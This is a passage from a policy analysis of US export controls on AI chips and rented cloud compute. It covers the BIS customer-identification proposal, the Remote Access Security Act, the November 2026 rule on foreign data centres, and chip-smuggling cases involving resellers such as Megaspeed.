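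Separately, a provider would have had to report when it knew, or had reason to know, of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have sent these reports to their American provider to pass on to the government. Each report would have included the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. BIS estimated that each report would take about 20 minutes to prepare.

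The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or prohibit accounts only for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or for customers in a country where such use was common. Each restriction would have expired after a year unless the Secretary extended it. Training a large model was not by itself a ground for restriction, so if BIS had learned that a foreign company was training a frontier model, it would have needed some other legal power to stop it.

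BIS's proposal did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. A Malaysian company that rented out its own servers would have had no duties either, because it was neither American nor reselling an American company's service. ByteDance's deal for 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would therefore probably have gone unreported.

### The objections

Voci (2024), who wrote to BIS for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that identification would do little to stop hackers because it relied on them to tell the truth, and they could instead use false papers, prepaid cards or login details stolen from an American customer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but also expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

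These are serious objections to identifying everyone who rents a server, but they are weaker against identifying only the few customers who train frontier models. A hacker may need a stolen account for only an afternoon, whereas a developer needs thousands of chips for weeks and will usually have negotiated a contract for them. A shell company with genuine papers could still deceive a provider. But Voci himself asked the government to separate the AI rules from the cybersecurity rules, and separating them would have let BIS set a different threshold for the AI rules.

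Cost was another concern. BIS estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total, because it did not know how many companies would be affected. The lower figure assumes about 25 providers. The higher one adds every US telecommunications reseller, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services. Many companies besides large AI clouds had an interest in the rule. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) represented data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, most of them small or medium-sized businesses.

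Voci warned that providers would have to build new compliance teams, and asked for lighter duties on smaller companies. BIS had considered excluding small companies altogether but decided that hackers could exploit the gap. That reasoning makes sense for cybersecurity, since an attacker may need only a small server, but it is weaker for AI training, which a small provider often cannot support.

The Chamber also feared that American companies would lose foreign business. Voci pointed out that cloud providers in other countries generally did not verify identities, and that European regulators already worried about US government access to their citizens' data. He asked BIS to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allied countries. Either change would reduce the burden on trade, but a developer from a country of concern could then try to rent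 through a company in an exempt country.

### What became of the proposal

BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, shows no later step. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the training reports. This did not affect his own 2021 order, the basis for the identification duty.

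Since then, BIS has asked chip suppliers to pay more attention to what their customers do. In May 2025 it told companies that supply advanced chips or services to cloud providers to treat the training of models for companies headquartered in China as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use or use in weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule goes further, with suppliers expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

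That rule also requires some direct reporting. American-headquartered companies can receive advanced chips in Malaysia and four other countries without the licence other buyers there need, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives BIS regular information from companies it already knows, but it is much narrower than a general duty to report large training runs.

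Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their advanced chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government could use these figures to locate large clusters and estimate how heavily they are used, but not to identify who is using them.

The European Union has focused on the companies that develop and deploy AI. In 2024 Heim and colleagues criticised both the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110 for lacking practical ways to detect violations, such as randomised inspections. Compute providers' records could help regulators detect violations, even where the main duties fall on developers.

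### Developers that own their chips

A duty on cloud providers misses developers that train models in their own data centres, and it may give others a reason to buy chips instead of renting them. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own compute use, and Heim and colleagues later included in-house compute in their proposal.

In 2024, a duty on cloud providers to report all large customers would already have left a large gap, because some leading AI companies managed their own data centres. It would have missed Meta, which used most of its compute itself, but covered OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic, which relied on Amazon and Google. All three were developing advanced models. The January 2024 proposal would have missed all three, because it covered only foreign customers.

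More recent purchases suggest that owning and renting both remain important. Hyperscalers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the 2026 quarter described earlier. That figure does not separate the chips they rent out from those they keep for their own models, so it is not enough to determine the size of the gap. Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Tencent, have sought to rent large amounts of compute abroad. ByteDance, which Heim and colleagues list among the hyperscalers, both owns and rents compute.

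Compute is harder to count when a company owns some chips and rents others. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations on its own chips and then another 6 × 10²⁵ on rented ones. The model has passed the 10²⁶ threshold, but the cloud provider has seen only half of the work. The developer would have to report its total use, and the provider could then confirm the rented part.

A reporting duty alone would probably not persuade many developers to build their own data centres, because identity checks and a short report cost very little compared with a large cluster. Egan and Heim also note that most developers find it impractical to build and maintain the facilities they need. The incentive to build would be stronger if developers expected reporting to lead to refusals or feared that it would expose commercial secrets. Applying the same duty to in-house clusters would remove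 much of this incentive, since developers could no longer avoid the report by buying their own chips.

But a rule for in-house clusters could not simply copy the cloud rule. A company does not need to check its own identity, and although it can secure its data centre and keep records, nobody outside the company can verify those records or cut off its access. Heim and colleagues warn that developers' own reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. A cloud provider with close commercial ties to a developer may also be reluctant to challenge it, but the provider at least has separate records. For in-house clusters, a government would need its own inspectors or independent evidence, such as chip sales and electricity use.

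The gap matters less for denying compute to Chinese companies than for oversight, which has to cover domestic developers. Controls on chip sales already limit what Chinese companies can own, so requiring cloud providers to identify and report large customers covers much of their remaining access to compute. It still doesn't cover chips that a company has smuggled, stockpiled or bought from a Chinese maker.

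Extending the duty would also require legal changes. Executive Order 13984 concerns foreign customers of cloud services, so it is a poor basis for requiring an American company to report on its own data centre. Egan and Heim thought that covering in-house clusters and hardware suppliers would probably require a new executive order.

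## The case for licensing large rentals to restricted companies

Under the January 2024 proposal, a Chinese company could have trained a frontier model on rented American chips and kept its account even after being reported to the government. Supporters of licensing want the government to decide whether to allow a large rental before it begins. A restricted company could still rent a few hundred chips without permission, but it would need a license to rent more.

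### Why treat renting like buying

The United States restricts chip sales to Chinese companies because of what they could do with the chips, and they could do most of it with rented chips. Suppose BIS refuses to let a Chinese company buy 10,000 B300s because it might train a model that helps the Chinese military. If the company rents 10,000 B300s in Malaysia instead, it can train the same model and copy the weights to China.

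Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, made this argument when they introduced the Senate version of RASA in December 2025. McCormick wanted possession and remote access to "face equivalent scrutiny when national security risks are present". Wyden objected that foreign countries could avoid export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025, for both quotations).

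The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its November 2026 control on rentals "a logical extension of existing controls", because sellers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country for a restricted company. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats rental as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips directly to China.

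The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports RASA, cites reports that China could remotely access 670,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that this would increase China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. If that is right, rented chips would make up more than a third of the total, and a ban on sales alone would not affect them. The estimate depends on outside reports of how much Chinese companies are renting, so IAPS states it conditionally.

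Renting still differs from owning in ways that matter for security. The provider can meter a customer's use and cut the customer off, and a military laboratory has good reason not to run classified work on machines that a foreign company controls. The argument that renting is equivalent to owning is therefore weaker for direct military use than for commercial developers, who can train a model on rented chips and later share the weights with the military.

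BIS restricts purchases more tightly than rentals. A restricted company generally needs a licence to buy even one advanced chip, but it can rent several hundred without a licence. BIS also starts from a presumption of denial when a restricted company wants to buy the most powerful chips, whereas it reviews large rentals case by case. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes an exception for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which also get case-by-case review. An H100 is below that TPP limit but a B200 is well above it, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting B200s than of buying them. One possible justification is that a provider can still end a rental if the risk grows.

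### The Remote Access Security Act

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House in April 2025 with five colleagues from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). On 12 January 2026 he moved to suspend the rules and pass it (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), a procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. The Senate then referred it to its banking committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*).

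The vote shows wide support for giving BIS the power to control remote access, but it is weak evidence of how members want BIS to use that power, because the bill creates no restrictions.

The House text gives BIS broad discretion. It covers access to items subject to the EAR "by a foreign person through a network connection, including the internet". Baker McKenzie, which quotes this wording, reads it as including both rented machines and finished software. Items subject to the EAR include advanced chips and ordinary commercial goods that appear on no control list.

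The Senate text, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, which sets technical specifications for sensitive goods, and it limits "cloud infrastructure service" to IaaS. It also applies only when the person gaining access has a specified connection to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. The November 2026 rule covers companies from 24 embargoed countries and Macau, according to Katten.

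McCormick's office gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. The Commerce Department could require a licence if it determined that the access posed a national security risk. The bill names high-risk uses, including surveillance that undermines human rights and training AI models for automated cyberattacks.

RASA had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis of the new rule. The firm notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because BIS assumed it needed the additional power. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

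BIS has meanwhile gone ahead under its existing powers, though their extent is disputed. RASA would still matter after the November 2026 rule because it could give BIS clearer legal authority to control rentals and let the agency control access to chips that never leave the United States.

### Which cloud services should the law cover?

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model on 5,000 H100s. It could rent the machines directly and install its own software (IaaS), or upload its code and data to a managed training service whose software assigns the chips (PaaS). Both could produce the same model, but IAPS argues that the Senate text would cover only IaaS. A provider might even avoid the law by adding some management software to a plain machine rental service.

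IAPS proposes defining "cloud infrastructure service" to include both IaaS and PaaS, as Mell and Grance define them. The definition would expressly cover managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". IAPS would still limit the bill to items on the Commerce Control List, which should leave out most ordinary web development platforms because their customers don't need controlled chips.

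The word "operate" could cause difficulty. A company that uploads its own model to a platform and runs it there clearly operates it. It is less clear whether a company operates a model built by the provider when it only sends that model questions, which is closer to SaaS.

If RASA covered SaaS, BIS could require licences for access to American AI models as well as to chips. According to IAPS, the House text already appears to go this far. A chatbot user in Shanghai, after all, accesses a controlled chip over the internet. The same power could apply to other specialised software, such as chip design tools.

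The Commerce Department has already tried to control access to particular models. The Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. According to IAPS, the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. It relied on controls meant for foreign military and intelligence users, and defined the restricted activity as taking the model out of the United States "in any manner".

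When a foreign customer uses a chatbot, the model's weights stay on the provider's machines. Anthropic nevertheless shut off access in its application. IAPS infers that the company understood the letter to cover remote use, but is unsure whether current law gives the government authority over such use.

If RASA covered software as a service (SaaS) broadly, it could give the executive branch what IAPS calls "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". But leaving SaaS out would not stop the government from using older powers that fit AI models badly. IAPS therefore thinks Congress could include SaaS if it carefully set out what BIS may and may not control.

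The argument from equivalence supports covering PaaS much more clearly than SaaS. A developer can build its own model on either rented machines or a managed platform. Someone who uses a finished model gets useful answers, but not the general-purpose computing power that the chip controls are meant to deny. A government may also have good reasons to restrict powerful models, but those need a separate argument.

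### What triggers a licence under the November 2026 rule

BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Macau Daily Times, 2026). The main control on rentals is in new section 744.24 of the EAR.

The section regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. This applies in every foreign country, so it covers a data centre in Norway as well as one in Malaysia. The section also covers servers that contain advanced chips, and related software and technology.

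The threshold applies to the access a data centre provides, not the size of a shipment. If a data centre already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier needs a licence to send it even 50 more. If another data centre has no restricted customers and expects none, section 744.24 does not require a licence to send it 50,000 H100s.

BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but The National Law Review worked out approximate figures.

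| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

BIS has set the limit far below what a company would need for a frontier training run. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan was about 45 times the limit. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would take more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that Executive Order 14110 used as its reporting threshold. The limit therefore also covers companies that rent chips to adapt smaller models or to serve finished ones to customers.

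WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much without a licence. But the earlier limit applied to the chips a customer bought in a year, while the new one applies to the access restricted companies have at any one time.

A data centre can also need a licence because of its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the control covers compute for an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Suppose a Singapore developer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and sells a chatbot service to a Chinese retailer. Read literally, the rule could require the data centre to get a licence even though the retailer never rents a chip. The data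 centre would also have to decide whether to count all 1,000 chips or only the share that serves the retailer. The rule therefore comes close to controlling SaaS, which the Senate version of RASA leaves out.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up restricted companies' access across "linked data centers", so a provider cannot stay below the limit just by dividing a rental between connected sites. Under the definition Steptoe quotes, a digital connection is enough to link separate facilities if it lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

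The quoted definition uses "and", which suggests that facilities must do all of these things to count as "linked". Katten's summary uses "or", which would cover many more networks. For example, two sites might copy data between them as a backup without ever sharing a customer's work. Under the stricter reading, a provider could count their chips separately.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether a provider must count different restricted customers' access together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. Katten advises providers to track compute for each customer group. A cautious provider would also keep a running total for all its restricted customers, because BIS describes the control as applying to access by "companies", plural.

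Morrison Foerster suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted companies from those that serve everyone else. This would make the first group easier to count, but it could also make a provider less efficient, since cloud companies save money by moving work to whichever machines are free.

### Who needs the licence

Section 744.24 applies to the sender of the chips and to anyone who holds them later. The owner or operator of a data centre may need a licence even if it played no part in importing them.

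BIS does this by treating a change of use as a transfer within a foreign country. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers. No restricted company will use them, so the supplier does not need a licence under this section. Six months later the data centre agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in the same racks, but the data centre must get BIS's permission before the new customer starts using them.

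According to WilmerHale, American companies are not exempt when they run data centres abroad. An American hyperscaler in Malaysia therefore has the same duty under this section as a local provider, although the rule treats American-headquartered buyers more favourably in its separate country licences.

A company also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product if it knows that the product is going to a data centre with a prohibited use. The de minimis rule, under which foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts normally fall outside the EAR, does not apply in that case. National Law Review notes that licence exceptions, which let companies send some controlled goods without applying for a licence, are not available for this control unless BIS provides otherwise.

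BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as applying where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. That rule could cover a small provider that rents 300 of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company, even though the rental is below the limit in the newer section 744.24.

### What suppliers must find out

The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, which might tempt some suppliers not to ask. BIS addresses this in a note to section 744.24, which requires suppliers to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's customer checks to show BIS that they did not know of a prohibited use.

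If a data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before going ahead. A data centre might refuse because its contracts require confidentiality. The supplier could ask it to get permission from its customers, or look for other evidence of who they are. If neither worked, the supplier would have to apply for a licence or abandon the sale.

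The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people and companies in restricted countries. The National Law Review reports that BIS included this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Without the requirement, a Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore, transfer its rental contract to that company and present it as an ordinary local customer.

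The ownership check is broader than the test for needing a licence. Suppose a Chinese fund holds 30 per cent of a company that is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent. The supplier is expected to learn about the stake, but on BIS's wording the stake alone would not mean the rental needed a licence, because the test depends on whether the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. Jones Day describes the test more broadly, as covering any customer that Chinese individuals or companies own or control. On that reading, a majority stake held from China could be enough to require a licence, wherever the company is headquartered. Suppliers that follow the broader reading may turn away customers whom BIS would allow.

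A supplier that decides a shipment needs no licence must still tell the buyer in writing that renting above the threshold to restricted companies would need permission, and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. BIS can also send "is informed" letters requiring a licence in particular cases, whatever the supplier knows.

Providers may need to rewrite their contracts to collect this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing agreements may not give a provider the right to ask who its customers are serving. Katten recommends adding terms that ban use by restricted companies and resale to them, and that let the provider audit customers and suspend their accounts. The firm also advises lenders to check export compliance before they finance a data centre. This would give banks and funds a reason to ask about users they previously had no need to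 know about.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show people, such as the next video in a feed or products in an online shop. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips above the threshold without a licence if the chips are for recommender systems, because BIS does not think these systems pose the same national security threat. The supplier has to report who the customer is, how much compute the data centre provides and what checks the supplier has made.

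The exemption is narrow. BIS's definition, as quoted by Steptoe, covers systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. The exemption might cover chips that ByteDance used only to recommend TikTok videos, but not if it also used them to train a chatbot.

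This could be hard to verify, because the same chip can run a recommender system and train a language model. Even a provider that can tell training from running a finished model would have to rely partly on the customer's word, because developers also train recommender systems.

Katten has also found a conflict in BIS's document. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but BIS writes in the introduction that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Courts usually give more weight to the text of a regulation than to its introduction, but the firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

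### Licences and the 90-day period

BIS will review applications case by case, so a provider could get a licence but cannot count on one. A presumption of approval would have made the rule closer to a reporting duty, and a presumption of denial closer to a ban. How strict the rule is in practice will depend largely on how BIS decides the first applications.

Nscale, a London neocloud, has to apply for a licence to keep supplying Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). ByteDance, which rents through a Singapore subsidiary, once accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue. Nscale plans to list its shares in the United States at a valuation of $35 billion, so a refusal could also affect investors.

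Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the 90-day transition period ends on 17 February 2027 for data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies. Providers must have the licence by then, so one that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

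It is not clear what a provider would violate by continuing without a licence. Section 744.24 applies when somebody ships a chip or changes its use. A data centre that installed its chips in 2025 and has always rented them to the same Chinese company has done neither since the rule took effect. BIS says only that such data centres will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. BIS also doesn't define "significant", which the firm thinks probably refers to the 12 million threshold.

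Even if the legal duty is uncertain, the threat of losing future chip supply could work. A neocloud competes by offering the newest chips, so it may drop a Chinese customer rather than risk that supply. A provider that expects to earn most of its money from its existing chips might take the risk.

### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is chips in data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 does not apply to a chip that an American company installs in Texas, because the chip has never left the country. The National Law Review points out that BIS also refers specifically to foreign data centres in describing the customer checks, and to data centres outside the United States in its introduction.

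A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 B300s in Texas without a licence under section 744.24, while the same rental in Malaysia would need one. An American cloud company with data centres in both places would face different rules for the same customer and chips. This difference is hard to reconcile with the argument from equivalence, since the customer can train the same model in either place.

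No general rule requires the owners of American data centres to identify foreign customers or report large training runs, even though the government has more practical power over these data centres than over foreign ones. RASA could close this gap, but BIS would still have to use its new power to write a rule.

The rule is meant to deny computing power to restricted companies, not to oversee AI developers in general, so it leaves out American and European developers, however powerful their models are. A restricted company can also keep a rental just under the threshold for years.

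### Early criticism

Much of the detailed early commentary comes from law firms whose clients have to comply, and it focuses on cost and uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the control to be "onerous for companies to apply in practice", because providers must find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider writing to BIS about the threshold and the method of adding up compute in particular. They can do so until 19 January 2027, but must follow the rule in the meantime.

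These complaints are strongest where the wording leaves honest companies unsure what to do. BIS could resolve several of them without weakening the control, for example by stating whether providers must combine different customers' compute and settling the conflict over recommender systems. Raising the threshold would be a bigger concession, although 20 times the threshold would still be less compute than a frontier developer typically uses.

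People who want tighter controls can object that BIS has not covered American data centres or committed to refusing licences. A future administration could approve most applications without changing the rule. IAPS had already argued, in its brief on RASA, that BIS needed clear authority from Congress to control rented compute. The rule does not provide that authority, so supporters of licensing still have reason to want the bill.

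## The case for duties on resellers and every later holder of the chips

Rental licences and customer checks mainly apply to data centre operators. Before a server reaches a data centre, it may pass through a distributor, a reseller and a freight company, none of which rents out computing power. If a rule covers only listed kinds of business, smugglers have a reason to use a kind that isn't listed. Supporters of the broadest rules therefore want each new holder of a chip to take on the restrictions that bound the previous one.

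Suppose a bank finances 2,000 H100s for an Indonesian cloud company, which then goes bankrupt. The bank seizes the chips and hires an auctioneer to sell them. The bank and the auctioneer now decide where these advanced chips go next, though neither is a chip maker or a cloud provider. A duty that covered resellers and every later holder of the chips would require them to find out who the buyer was.

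US export law already applies partly to later holders of chips. A foreign-made chip subject to the EAR remains so after somebody builds it into a server abroad, as National Law Review points out. The rental control in section 744.24 also applies regardless of who first exported the chips, according to A&O Shearman. Shipping advanced chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but sellers lose track of chips after a few resales.

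Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He also said that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang was defending Nvidia, but if he is right, duties on Nvidia and its direct customers are not enough, and somebody further along the supply chain has to be responsible too.

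Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, treated smuggling, "third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as parts of one problem (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

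A duty on every holder would cover a great many people, since Nvidia has said that millions of controlled chips are in use in businesses, homes and schools. If each owner had to investigate the buyer of a used graphics card, BIS would receive far more paperwork than it could read. Supporters can propose exempting small quantities, but a smuggler could then try to split a large order into small ones.

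### How resellers divert chips

The higher price of AI chips in China lets smugglers pay several middlemen. In October 2026 a rack of B300s reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A smuggler who bought a rack for $600,000 could pay three middlemen $300,000 each and still have $1.3 million for shipping and profit.

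The publicly known cases follow a similar pattern. A company that can lawfully buy the chips places the order, so the supplier sees an acceptable buyer. The paperwork names a plausible final user in a permitted country or disguises what is in the boxes. After delivery, the buyer or another company ships the servers on to China.

The US Department of Justice has prosecuted one such network in Operation Gatekeeper. The case involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Houston, pleaded guilty. The department alleges the network used warehouses across the United States to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips. In December 2025 the department announced that it had detained two more men, whom it accuses of conspiring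 with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. That would mean the final user took part in the scheme.

If the chips cost $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300, seven times as many as a restricted company can rent under section 744.24 without triggering a licence. The chips were falsely labelled before they left the United States, so a check on foreign data centres would not have caught them, but a duty on American resellers and freight companies to verify their cargo might have.

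Prosecutors have since brought a much larger case, accusing several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro of smuggling around $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). If the charges are true, the diversion began with employees of a company that Nvidia supplied directly, so checking only the resellers would have missed it. By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

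Investigators often need an insider, such as a warehouse worker who sees colleagues changing the labels. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects with their help. It would also protect them from dismissal and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). After the Senate vote, the bill still needed to pass the House.

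### What is known about Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is less settled than Hsu's. The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 but announced no charges against the company, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The company began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state-backed investors. It then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov summarises in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Later reports put the deals at $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

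Most of the chips did not come directly from Nvidia. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which draws on the same investigation, cites trade records that point to the American branch of a Chinese company previously penalised for supplying technology to the military. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to rent them to customers in China. This arrangement was not necessarily illegal at the time, but it could have been if somebody had shipped the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

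In September 2024 a BIS official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. People familiar with the inspection told the New York Times that some Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, and that American officials worried Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to Sky News Arabia's retelling, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

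The investigation intensified in May 2025, when the Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records. In June, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia made its "no sell" decision the same month, and Jensen Huang later testified that it followed blocked attempts to inspect some shipments.

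Nvidia was more reassuring in public. A spokesman said the company had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of chips going to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after the "no sell" decision, that Nvidia had found "no diversion".

The New York Times has also reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after that decision. The chips may have come from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the Times report is right, putting Megaspeed on a list did not stop chips from reaching its subsidiary.

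In November 2026, Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips brought into the country, according to a November report in The Korea Times.

On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. Anyone supplying them with an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Ten days later Huang testified that Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China, and that it was learning about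 the company's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are".

The Entity List binds every later holder of a chip, but only in dealings with the companies named on it. A smuggler can set up a new company faster than BIS can list it, so some rules are meant to apply to the hardware no matter who buys it.

### Four ways to follow the hardware

Governments and suppliers have tried or proposed several designs.

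| Design | Example | Who bears the duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licensing | AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters and resellers, plus data-centre operators that accept conditions in return for approval | Rescinded without enforcement |
| Licensing by destination | November 2026 rule's country licences | Anyone who sends chips to the listed countries or transfers them there | In force |
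| Supplier's conditions | Nvidia's limit on Chinese custom | Cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips | Reported, but not confirmed by Nvidia |
| Location verification | Chip Security Act | Companies that export or resell chips, with a reporting duty for chip makers | Bill awaiting final passage |

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s and sells them to a second Malaysian company. The second company sells them to a third, also in Malaysia, which secretly ships them to China. That shipment is illegal under any of these designs, but the designs differ in who has to act before it happens and whether anybody would notice.

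### Worldwide licensing with approved operators

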